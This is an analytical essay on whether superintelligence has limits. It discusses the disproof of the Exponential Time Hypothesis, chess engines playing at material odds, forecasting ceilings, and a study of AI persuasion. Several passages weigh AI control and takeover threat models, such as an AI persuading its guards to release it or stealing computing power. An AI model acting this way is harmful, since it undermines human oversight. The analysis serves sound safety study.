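Many of the more precise limits in complexity theory are also conjectures. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced in 1999, states that for some constant *c* > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(*cn*) in the worst case. The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions* describes it as the claim that one has to try nearly every combination, which is too strong. Algorithms that take about 2^(0.39*n*) steps were already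 known, and they are consistent with the hypothesis. The hypothesis rules out an algorithm whose exponent becomes a negligible fraction of *n* as *n* grows.

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had found such an algorithm. The model had produced the proof on 16 October, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. A few hours after the announcement, Anthropic said its own model had reached a nearly identical proof, also on 16 October, according to GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*.

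Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. Leaving out a smaller factor, it is

2^(*C* × *n* × log log *n* / √log *n*)

where *C* is an unspecified constant. The fraction log log *n* / √log *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, which is enough to refute the hypothesis, but it shrinks extremely slowly. If *C* were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the algorithm would be no better than trying every setting of 65,536 switches. It would overtake the older algorithms only at around 10¹⁶⁸ switches, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

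Both companies said they had checked their proofs in Lean, a programming language for verifying mathematics. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, an article about a different proof, explains that a small core program tests every step against basic axioms. Programmers have written that core in several languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in the others. People still have to confirm that Lean checked the statement they meant, but this takes much less work than reading the proof.

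The hypothesis is very probably false, and specialists seem largely persuaded of this. Computational Complexity's blogger had not verified the proof but thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was "toast", and linked to simpler follow-up proofs by two other computer scientists. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams, who had long doubted the hypothesis, agreed to lead an independent review, though they wrote that taking part should not count as certification. According to *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026), their verdict was still pending on 7 November, and none seems to have appeared by the start of December. Genewein and colleagues cautiously call the proofs "candidate refutations" in their revised text, whereas Siggy (2026), in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis*, was by then presenting the result to blog readers as a disproof.

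An analyst who treated the hypothesis as a limit on superintelligence in September would have had to drop that limit in October because of work by AI systems that nobody classes as superintelligent. The result matters a good deal to theorists such as Daniel Lokshtanov, who said that about 50 of his papers might become irrelevant or need another look, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*. It matters much less to anyone assessing what AI can do, because the hypothesis had hardly restricted practical computing while people believed it, and disproving it makes little more possible. P versus NP is still open, and the result does not directly break existing encryption.

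### Questions that no program can answer

The logical limits are proven. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Kurt Gödel had shown a few years earlier that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic, and simple enough for a machine to list, leaves some true statements unprovable.

Neither theorem prevents anyone from answering the question for a particular program. In 2024, a largely amateur online group settled it for every machine of Turing's design with five internal states and two symbols. The longest-running machine that stops takes 47,176,870 steps. Mathematicians have also built machines with several hundred states whose behaviour the standard axioms of mathematics cannot settle, if those axioms are consistent. The boundary lies somewhere between these sizes, but nobody has shown that a useful invention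 or a dangerous weapon depends on a machine beyond it.

### Are the limits close enough to matter?

Walsh used his argument from limits against the idea of runaway growth in machine intelligence. He did not doubt that machines would surpass people, and in 2016 he expected them to do so within 30 or 40 years. But he suggested that intelligence might have limits of its own, besides those of physics. For comparison, he cited Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships, based on how group size varies with brain size in primates. He saw no reason to think that people are close to the limit on intelligence, and little reason to think that the limit must be far above them.

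In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) replied that the limits certainly exist but may be too far away to have any practical effect. He accepted that undecidable problems will remain undecidable, but pointed out that a machine does not have to solve them to count as superintelligent.

Computers could become hundreds of thousands of times more efficient before reaching Landauer's bound, which supports Yampolskiy's position, but weather forecasters are already most of the way to their apparent limit, as Walsh's position would suggest. We can't infer much about intelligence in general from either example, because the gap between human performance and the best possible performance varies so much by task.

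Some of Yampolskiy's other replies are weaker. He suggested that quantum computers would avoid the limits from complexity theory. As far as anyone knows, though, a quantum computer searching by brute force would only reduce 2^*n* steps to about 2^(*n*/2), so it could handle twice as many switches, but the number of steps would still grow exponentially.

They also disagreed about diminishing returns. Walsh noted that if each generation of a self-improving system gains half as much as the one before, its total improvement is bounded. A system that starts at 1 and gains 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, will never reach 2. Yampolskiy answered that diminishing gains can still add up without limit, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …. This is true, but that series grows so slowly that in practice it is hard to distinguish from one that stops growing. It needs more than 12,000 terms to reach 10 and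 about 272 million to reach 20.

Yampolskiy's earlier work, which he quotes in the reply, contains an example that is more useful for policy. Computer scientists solved checkers in 2007 and showed that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as in noughts and crosses. Existing programs already play checkers as well as it can be played.

### Climate, extinct species and ageing

Genewein and colleagues also decline to promise that the pre-industrial climate and biodiversity can be restored. Returning the air to its pre-industrial level of carbon dioxide would mean removing about 1.1 trillion tonnes, plus whatever the oceans then released. The laws of thermodynamics require at least 0.45 billion joules to separate each tonne from the air. For 1.1 trillion tonnes, that minimum is less than one year of the world's energy consumption. Present machines need perhaps 15 or 20 times as much. This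 part of the restoration is therefore physically possible, but that doesn't settle whether anybody would build the machines or pay for the energy.

The missing information is a more serious obstacle to restoring biodiversity. Nobody can copy the genome of a beetle that died out before anyone collected a specimen. A superintelligence might design a similar beetle from its living relatives, but it could not check the result against the original.

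Ageing is less clear. No known law of physics forbids a body from repairing itself indefinitely, since it can draw energy from food, and bowhead whales can live for more than 200 years. A cure might require repairs to trillions of cells that nobody can inspect one by one, or it might work through a few signals that cells already respond to. Computational hardness results don't settle the question, because they concern worst cases and a human body may not be one. Because of the limit on real time, directly demonstrating that a treatment begun at 60 keeps people alive to 150 would take at least 90 years, although a group of unusually healthy 100-year-olds would be good evidence much sooner. Genewein and colleagues concede that their limits leave it unclear whether such a treatment is possible.

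## Chess at material odds: what far superior play cannot recover

Nobody can measure how much further medicine could improve, but chess games can show how much a stronger player can give away and still win. In a game at *material odds*, the stronger side starts with fewer pieces. Chess engines are now far better than any person, so odds games against them repeatedly test greater ability against greater resources.

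Players measure ability with Elo ratings. Someone rated *D* points above an opponent should on average score this fraction of the points, with a draw counting as half:

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

A player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score 76%, and one rated 800 points above is expected to score 99%. On the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, a FIDE master has reached 2300, most international masters have reached 2400, and most grandmasters have reached 2500. The best human players are a little above 2800. The best engines are rated roughly 3600, but those ratings come from games between engines. With equal material, an engine beats people so consistently that the score hardly shows how much stronger it is. The material handicap that brings the score back to 50% is a better measure of the difference.

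Textbooks count a knight or bishop as three pawns, a rook as five and a queen as nine. In *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, Larry Kaufman values a knight at 3, a bishop at 3.5, a rook at 4 and a queen at 8 in the starting position, where a rook is still stuck in its corner.

### From one pawn to a rook

Deep Blue's lead over Kasparov in 1997 was small. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, an August 2026 essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, says that a one-pawn handicap was enough to put humans ahead again. In 2007 the engine Rybka started a pawn down against the grandmaster Jaan Ehlvest and beat him. The next year it started a knight down against a FIDE master and lost all four games. By about 2015 the best engine, starting a knight down, was roughly level with ordinary grandmasters in *blitz*, where each player has only a few minutes.

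Volunteers have since adapted Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on the ideas behind Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, to play without a knight, a rook or a queen. By December 2025, these versions had played more than a million games on the website Lichess. In the table, "3+2" means three minutes for the game plus two seconds for each move.

| Leela plays without | Opponent | Clock | Score (Leela first) |
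|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Fabiano Caruana, world top ten | 3+2 | 12.5–0.5 |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura, world top ten | Blitz | 14–2 |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3+2 | 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | 3+2 | 44.5–14.5 |
| Rook | 17 players in Jerusalem, average about 2166 | 90+30 | 22–9 |
| Queen, opponent without a knight | Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong | 3+1 | 14–20 |
| Queen | Grandmaster Andrey Belozerov, 2400 | 3+2 | 14.5–0.5 |
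| Queen | Ehlvest, 2532 | 3+0 | 3–1 |
| Queen | International master Levy Rozman | 5+3 | 2–3 |

Most of these scores come from Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the bots on his home computers and has an interest in their success. Not all of the matches were clean tests. Kaufman (2025) notes in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura had White, and so the first move, in eight of his 14 games at rook odds. Nakamura had expected the larger handicap to help him more than it did.

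Slow games are much harder for the engine. A commenter in *Navara vs Leela Knight Odds Match* (2024) predicted that Leela would not win a single knight-odds game against the grandmaster David Navara at anything slower than 5+3. In January 2025, an improved version played the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, a former US champion, with an hour each on the clock. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) quotes Kaufman's update that Benjamin led 4–3 with one game left. Benjamin won the match, but it was close.

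The Jerusalem event, in November 2025, offered prize money and ruled out cheating. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), no human won a rook-odds game with an accuracy below 97%, a Lichess figure for how well a player's moves hold up under computer analysis. Leela Chess Zero estimates from such results how good a person must be to score 50% in slow games:

| Handicap | Approximate value in pawns | Break-even FIDE rating |
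|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 | 2600 |
| Rook | 4 | 2400 |
| Two knights | 6 | 2000 |

Each extra pawn offsets about 200 rating points, the same figure Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used in 2023. The fit is less impressive than it looks, because the project used the same event to estimate the rook's value. The two-knight figure is largely a guess, since only five games tested it, three of them against children aged 12 or 13.

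Alexander puts the handicap engines can now give at 2.4 pawns. At 200 rating points a pawn, that would make slow games even for someone rated about 2720, so the figure is reasonable for elite grandmasters with hours to think. It is much too low for blitz, where top-50 grandmasters scored only 25% with an extra rook.

### The claim that no machine could win without its queen

Alexander reports that Fable, an AI model made by Anthropic, "seems extremely convinced" that no AI could ever play well enough to win at queen odds (starting without its queen). Fable predicted that perfect play would be three to five pawns better than that of human grandmasters. Alexander, who says he knows nothing about chess, could not follow its explanation. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made a similar claim in 2023, that a grandmaster should reliably crush AlphaZero at queen odds.

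In fast games, Leela had already done what Fable thought impossible. Restrepo (2025), in the forum thread *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, quotes Kaufman's astonished report that Belozerov had lost 14.5–0.5 in March 2025. Ehlvest, who had lost to Rybka in 2007 despite starting with an extra pawn, lost to Leela in July 2025 despite starting with an extra queen. He was 63 by then, and Restrepo quotes him explaining that he had moved too fast. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders may still be right about AlphaZero, which learned from games with the normal starting position.

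The result depends heavily on the clock. In spring 2025 Kaufman estimated that someone needed to be about as good as Nakamura to score 50% at queen odds with one minute for the whole game. With an extra second per move, a rating of 2550 was enough, and with three minutes plus two seconds per move, about 2350 was enough. His estimate for games of ten minutes or more was no lower, at 2355, even though more time should help the human. He allowed that some players had moved too fast or resigned too soon.

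Kaufman wrote that "with enough time strong players can win with an extra queen." Rozman won narrowly at 5+3, and Restrepo quotes Kaufman's comment that Benjamin could win consistently at 8+3. A weaker player, rated 1400, reported losing every game at 15+3.

Leela has improved since then, but nobody seems to have staged a serious queen-odds match between it and a grandmaster at a slow time control. Extending the rate of 200 points a pawn to eight pawns gives a break-even rating of about 1600, the level of an ordinary club player. This is a long extrapolation, but even if it is off by several hundred points, a grandmaster would win such a match easily. Fable's claim about grandmasters is therefore probably right for slow chess and wrong for blitz.

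### How the odds engines beat people

Fable's one exception to its claim was that a machine might win if it could put the equivalent of an *adversarial example* on the board, meaning an input designed to make a particular kind of mind make mistakes. The odds engines do a mild version of this.

An ordinary engine chooses its moves on the assumption that its opponent will find the best reply. When it is a queen down, it therefore rates every move as losing and has little basis for choosing a line that a person would find difficult. The volunteers instead trained Leela on hundreds of thousands of games in which one side played a piece down against a network that imitates human players. Kolby Mcgowan, one of the volunteers, explains in Kaufman's thread that this teaches the engine to look for moves people are likely to miss.

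More calculation can make an odds engine play worse. According to *Search-contempt* (2025), Leela's play at queen odds used to improve until it examined about 800 positions per move, then decline as it began to play like an ordinary engine. At knight odds, the decline began at about 20,000 positions. The paper's remedy is to keep the engine's model of its opponent fixed at a modest level while the search continues. This gained about 150 rating points against people online, but it causes an occasional blunder. Kaufman (2025) explained later in the queen-odds thread that Leela has to assume rather weak play from its opponent to have any chance of winning.

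Leela also avoids exchanging pieces, which keeps the position complicated. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that at odds, creating and maintaining tension matters much more than playing the best moves. One forum member thought this worked only because people fall for tricks, but Kaufman disagreed, since being behind 9 to 8 in material is better than being behind 5 to 4 against any opponent.

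Complicated positions take time to work out. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a contest where Leela played without its queen and its opponents played without a knight. Human wins typically took more than 70 moves. With three minutes per player (3+0), that allows about 2.6 seconds a move, and with an extra second added each move (3+1), about 3.6. Leela's results were more than 100 rating points worse at 3+1, though many of its opponents had also practiced by then. Xiong was the only player to win more games than he lost, and he had a losing record on his first day.

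### A ceiling against perfect play and a ceiling against people

Chess has not been solved, so there is no proof that a player who starts a knight down must lose to perfect play. But strong players don't doubt it, and if they are right, no machine could win or draw from that position against a perfect opponent. Leela scored 97% against Belozerov in blitz even without a queen, so the best possible score against him is at least that high. The rules and the winning moves for the side with more material are the same against either opponent, but a person has only a few seconds to find those moves.

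Many claims about what an AI "could not" do describe its limits against a perfect opponent, but policy depends on its limits against people. Even if a mathematician shows that no feasible computer can break a cipher, the cipher may not protect a bank if an employee gives a caller the password. To bound what an attacker could do, an analyst has to know how the defenders behave when they are tired or rushed.

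The largest material handicap Leela can overcome against people also shrinks as they learn how to play against it. *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* describes how its author eventually won by preparing an old opening that Leela handled badly. Restrepo, with a Lichess rating of about 2080, drew three blitz games at rook odds by locking the pawns and shuffling a piece back and forth, although Nakamura had just lost his match. This worked partly because Leela usually accepts a repetition when it is behind. An opponent with no reason to accept a draw would have kept playing until Restrepo ran out of time.

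### What carries over to policy

Chess is close to a pure contest of skill, yet enough extra material lets a weaker player beat a far stronger one. This is evidence against the assumption that greater intelligence defeats every safeguard. Under Vingean uncertainty, people can predict the winner without predicting the moves. Matches played at material odds show that a good prediction must also account for the handicap, the clock and the opponent's rating.

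The method may carry over better than the numbers. Evaluators could have an AI system try to break into a test network while they varied how much warning the defenders got, such as a day or a week. They could then record how much warning brought the attacker's success rate down to an acceptable level. This would show policymakers how much warning offsets the attacker's skill in one kind of attack, though evaluators would have to measure it again for each new system.

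Time is probably one of the more useful resources to test. In Jerusalem, where the humans had more time but Leela kept moving at blitz speed, Leela's performance rating at rook odds was about 600 points lower than in blitz against top grandmasters, a difference equivalent to about three pawns. But a policy that delays a confrontation with an AI system may give the system as much extra time to prepare as it gives people.

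Chess also differs from a real conflict in that both players can see the whole board and must follow the same rules. Leela cannot recruit its opponent's pieces, whereas an AI system that starts with few resources might earn money, steal computing power or persuade people to help it. There is also no agreed starting position for a real conflict, so nobody can say whether humanity's control of the power stations and factories is worth a pawn or a queen. And a chess player can play again after a bad defeat, as Xiong did, which may not be possible after a catastrophe.

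### Are narrow systems a preview of general ones?

Some writers treat machines that surpass people at one task as a preview of machines that will surpass them at nearly all tasks. Fox argues that as machines overtake people in one field after another, it will become harder to defend the view that AGI is possible but cannot go far beyond human general intelligence. Chess partly supports this. Engines kept improving after they passed the best human in 1997, so the game had no ceiling near the human level.

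But as Fox acknowledges, many separate successes at narrow tasks do not amount to a general system. Somebody still has to build one machine that can do all of these things. Chess is also unusually easy to learn by practice, because a computer can play millions of games against itself and get each result immediately, which nobody can do with running an economy.

Leela's skill is narrow even within chess. The volunteers trained the queen-odds version only as White. Kaufman cites a survey of its 3+2 games from March and April 2025, in which it was about 160 rating points weaker as Black.

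## AI as Normal Technology: two predictions of what AI would not do

In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan expected that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Chess engines play far better than people because chess rewards calculation, and computers calculate far faster. Kapoor and Narayanan argued that few tasks outside games are like this.

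A machine that was superhuman at both forecasting and persuasion would be hard to contain, because it could anticipate what governments and companies were about to do and talk the people guarding it into letting it out. If either ability has a ceiling near the human level, an analyst can rule out some of the worst scenarios without knowing how intelligent the machine is.

### Power instead of intelligence

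Kapoor and Narayanan count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word does not mean unimportant. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species whose intelligence will determine what happens to everyone else.

"AI as Normal Technology" treats power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, as what matters. Intelligence does not automatically bring power. A program that designs a perfect bridge changes nothing until somebody provides a site, a budget and a construction firm.

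People get most of their power from tools. Somebody born 10,000 years ago had much the same brain as somebody born today, but could not have predicted an eclipse or flown to another continent. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore think we should compare an AI system with people who use tools, including AI, rather than with unaided people. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with its help.

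Their third step concerns the limits on a machine's power. In a September 2025 guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that many of these limits "are (and should be) external to those systems", so a system cannot remove them by improving its own design. One example is the circuit breakers that stock exchanges adopted after the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading seems to have helped cause a sudden fall in prices. These halt trading when prices fall too fast, however capable the trading programs are.

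Kapoor and Narayanan want to prevent AI from acquiring power. They think people can control AI without a scientific breakthrough and without first making sure that it shares human goals. People who fear superintelligence usually assume that a capable enough system will acquire power whatever anyone does, so they worry mainly about its goals.

"AI as Normal Technology" also predicts that institutions will slow AI down. Factory owners got little benefit from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first generating station, because they had to redesign their factories around it. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Hospitals have good reason to adopt AI slowly. One widely used tool for detecting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests, then missed two-thirds of cases in practice. It had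 been relying partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

This assumption sets a bound on what AI would do, but it is more about people than about machines. A novice can similarly contain a strong chess program by knowing what it is connected to. Kapoor and Narayanan don't claim that the bound will hold forever. They describe a world with AI far more advanced than today's, and say they do not know what comes after it.

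### Replies to the argument

The journalist Derek Thompson accepted their account of the economy but disputed their view of the risks. He argued that AI develops dangerous abilities that surprise even its developers, and that this justifies extraordinary government action, such as stopping companies from releasing products. In their reply of May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan agreed that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Slow adoption in hospitals and factories is therefore little reason to worry less about hackers. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from each new ability, and on how much governments spend on strengthening defences.

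Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years, objected to the idea that people are already close to the best possible performance. Evolution on the African savanna did not select for accurate political forecasts, he wrote, so there is no particular reason to think people make the best forecasts possible. Kapoor and Narayanan answered that they had never meant a biological limit, because people keep improving as their tools and data improve. Alexander's point still removes one reason to expect a ceiling near the human level, though it doesn't show how far above that level the ceiling is.

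They also disagree about self-improving AI, which Alexander considers crucial. Kapoor and Narayanan had barely discussed it because they think obstacles in the outside world would remain however good the design became. But they conceded in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does learn to improve itself.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes that gradual effects would make AI a normal technology. Its author grants that the effects may be gradual at first, but calls it "deeply wrong" to think that controlling AI needs no technical breakthroughs. In *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant complains that the phrase "normal technology" brings to mind smartphones and autocorrect. Another recalls Narayanan saying that he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly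 general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. A legal scholar writing for Jotwell likes the phrase and expects people to misinterpret it in constructive ways.

The external limits also depend on people, who approve payments, grant passwords and decide when to restart trading. If a machine could persuade those people to act against their own interests, many of the limits would be only as strong as their judgment. The argument about power therefore depends on the prediction about persuasion more than that prediction's place in the essay suggests.

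### What they predicted

Kapoor and Narayanan predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, or at persuading people "to act against their own self-interest". They made this prediction particularly about teams of humans, and especially about those using simple automated tools.

Neither prediction has a date, and "meaningfully" has no numerical threshold. Both are still much more definite than most claims about what superintelligence could not do, and researchers can test them on existing systems.

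### How to score a forecast

A common way to grade forecasters is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives a government an 80% chance of losing an election. The score is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the government loses and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it wins. Lower scores are better, and anyone can get 0.25 by always answering 50%.

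The score also shows what a ceiling on forecasting would look like. Let *p* be the probability that the best possible use of the available information would give, and let *q* be the forecast. Over many such questions, the average score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The first term is *aleatoric uncertainty*, which remains however well anyone uses the information. If *p* is 70%, a perfect forecaster still averages 0.21. The second term is the forecaster's error, which skill can reduce to zero.

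Small differences in skill are therefore hard to detect. On questions with *p* at 70%, someone who says 65% has an average score 0.0075 better than someone who says 60%. But whenever the event doesn't happen, the person who said 60% gets the better score. The better forecaster needs about 150 independent questions to build a lead of twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck. Political questions are seldom independent, because one war can determine the answers to a dozen of them.

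Kapoor and Narayanan suspect that trained teams are already close to the first term, which they call the "irreducible error". AI as Normal Technology explains that this error is not fixed, since better polls would reduce it. They expect no large gap because forecasting, unlike chess, does not reward enormous amounts of calculation. They think a good team with the data and some simple software extracts almost all the information the data contains.

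### Do markets beat simple models?

Sharad Goel, Daniel Reeves and colleagues found some support for a low ceiling in 2010, when they compared prediction markets, where people bet on future events, with simple statistical models. Astral Codex Ten reports that the markets' typical error was only about 3% smaller than the models' for sports and 6% smaller for films' box-office takings. The sports model used which team was at home and how often each team had won, and the film model used how many screens a film was showing on and how many people had searched for it on Google.

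Alexander thinks these percentages make the markets look worse than they were. In the sports data, adding the teams' records to a model based only on which team was at home reduced the error by 0.8 points, and switching to the market reduced it by another 0.4, half as much as the records did. Sports leagues also deliberately make results hard to predict, for example by capping salaries so that no team can hire all the best players.

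Goel and colleagues anticipated the second objection. They looked separately at American football games between a team with a winning record and one with a losing record, whose results should be easier to predict. The best market's typical error was 13.0 points, compared with 13.5 for the simple model, so its advantage was still under 4%.

Politics may be different from sports. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, and the sports markets improved on that by about 0.04. Professional forecasters on Metaculus, a website that runs forecasting tournaments, improve on it by about 0.13. Sports results are therefore a poor guide to how predictable politics is, but this comparison doesn't show how much better than the professionals a forecaster could do. Some political questions are very easy, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month, and including them improves everyone's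 score.

### AI forecasters on Metaculus

In August 2026, Alexander put people and machines on one scale, using approximate figures based loosely on Metaculus's comparisons of AI with human forecasters.

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Answering 50% to everything | −20 |
| Average person | 0 |
| Best AI model without special software | 20 |
| Average of a crowd's forecasts | 25 |
| Best AI system built for forecasting | 30 |
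| Professional human forecasters | 35 |
| Samotsvety, perhaps the best human team | 40 to 50 |
| Perfect foresight | 100 |

By this measure, the best AI systems forecast better than the crowd and nearly as well as the professionals, and Alexander describes their performance as rising rapidly. The figure for specialised AI systems came from Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch, a forecasting company. Alexander notes the conflict of interest but trusts Schwarz because he worked from public information.

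AI systems have also entered Metaculus's seasonal cups, which are open to the public. A system from the British startup Mantic came eighth in the summer of 2025, and in 2026 an AI system won one of the cups for the first time. A cup has only a few dozen questions, so luck has a large effect on who wins. Most of the human entrants forecast alone, some as a hobby. Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction is about trained people, preferably in teams with software to help them, and by Alexander's figures the best such team was still at least 10 points ahead.

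### Three guesses at the ceiling

Alexander went on to ask how good a forecaster could possibly be. He borrowed the size of an improvement from somewhere else and supposed that the best possible AI would improve on the best people by the same amount. He did this three times, with a different source for each estimate:

- **Markets.** AI beats the best people by as much as the markets of 2010 beat simple models.
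- **Samotsvety.** AI beats Samotsvety by as much as Samotsvety beats other expert forecasters.
- **Chess.** People are as far from perfect forecasting as the best chess players are from perfect chess, which he takes to be about three pawns.

He then imagined a prediction market that good human forecasters had left at 50%, and asked what probability each ideal AI would give, on average, if the event was going to happen.

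| Source of the estimate | Highest possible score | Average forecast when the event happens | A forecaster who would average this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markets | 56 | 54% | Says 64% half the time and 36% otherwise |
| Samotsvety | 65 | 56% | Says 67% half the time and 33% otherwise |
| Chess | 85 | 62% | Says 75% half the time and 25% otherwise |

The last column, which is not Alexander's, helps explain his numbers, which represent a larger advantage than they seem to. Consider an AI that gives a probability of either 64% or 36% on questions where the market gives 50%, and suppose that events happen as often as its probabilities imply. Among the events that do happen, it will have given 64% in 64% of cases and 36% in the rest, for an average of about 54%. An investor or a general would highly value advice that could reliably tell a 64% chance from a 36% chance when everyone else saw even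 odds, even though it would still be wrong more than a third of the time.

Much of this is guesswork, as Alexander says. He estimated some of the scores in the first table with rough arithmetic, and relied increasingly on AI to do it. The scale compresses differences at the lower end, so it is risky to add and subtract scores as if every point represented the same difference. He also had to convert errors about football and films into Brier scores, and then into points on this scale, to get the first estimate.

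The other two estimates depend heavily on Samotsvety's score. Its published record suggests 50, but Alexander calls the page where the record appears "something of an advertisement", and a reviewer thought 40 more realistic. For his second estimate, Alexander adds the gap between Samotsvety and the professionals to Samotsvety's score. If that score is 50, the gap is 15 points and the estimate is 65. If it is 40, the gap is 5 and the estimate is 45. For the chess estimate he triples the gap, because he takes three pawns to be worth about three times the difference between the world champion and an average grandmaster. That would put the ceiling at 95 if Samotsvety scores 50, or 55 if it scores 40. Alexander gives 85 and doesn't show how he reached it. At 200 rating points a pawn, three pawns would be closer to twice the difference between the champion and an average grandmaster than three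 times.

More basically, none of the three estimates measures aleatoric uncertainty in politics. Each gives the size of an improvement in another field, or between two groups of people, and it is hard to see why the next improvement should be the same size. The estimates are useful mainly because they replace a dispute about whether AI could foresee the future with a dispute about a number. Alexander thinks there is a 70% chance that AI will end up far ahead of the best people, but under all three of his estimated ceilings, even an ideal forecaster would remain very uncertain about a question on which the market is evenly split.

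A low average would also hide results on particular questions. Whether AI will take most jobs by 2050 may depend on facts about technology and economics that a clever enough analyst could work out today. Prospect describes Kapoor and Narayanan as expecting AI to remain bad at predicting rare and surprising events, such as political revolutions. Such events matter most to governments, and they happen so rarely that a few years of tournaments would be little evidence of anyone's skill at predicting them.

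On evidence up to August 2026, the forecasting prediction had not failed, but professional forecasters had only a small lead over the best AI systems. The prediction will become harder to test fairly as people use better tools. If a team may consult the AI system it is competing against, it can copy the system's answers and do no worse, so the prediction can hardly fail. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote of "simple" tools, which seems to exclude this, but their guide counts AI among the tools that make people more capable. A test would have to fix the humans' tools in advance, much as Google DeepMind's definition of superintelligence fixes the year 2010.

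### AI against debaters and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders so far. The researchers, several of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation, and rated the proposal again. A computer randomly assigned participants to talk with an AI persuader, a human persuader, or, as a control, an AI that discussed something unrelated. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

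The human persuaders had strong incentives. The best in most groups could win £1,000, and many earned a bonus for each conversation. Some had come through a tournament that began with 1,154 people. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the proposals and spent an average of eight paid hours preparing. The canvassers were professional fundraisers who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

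| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in attitude, compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their score rose by one point, which could have been chance. The researchers also estimated how persuasive each of 275 people was, and found none reliably more persuasive than the AI. Among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the different human groups.

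The AI seems to have won by writing more, and faster, than the debaters. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limited AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims a persuader made correlated closely with how far opinions moved, and false claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones.

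In the fourth experiment, the persuader asked participants to give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, participants gave an average of 7 pence more when a canvasser asked and 21 pence more when the AI asked.

Most of the change in opinion did not last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

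The experiments favoured the AI in some respects. The persuaders wrote to strangers, and writing gives fast typists an advantage. Human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or begin typing before their partner had replied. A canvasser speaking in person, or an old friend, might do better.

### Against their own self-interest

These results refute the broader claim that AI cannot outdo trained people at persuasion. Kapoor and Narayanan's narrower claim was about persuading people to act against their own interests. Somebody who changes their mind about a policy has not acted, and has usually lost nothing. People who expect to lose something have more reason to resist, and they can ask a friend for advice or end the conversation.

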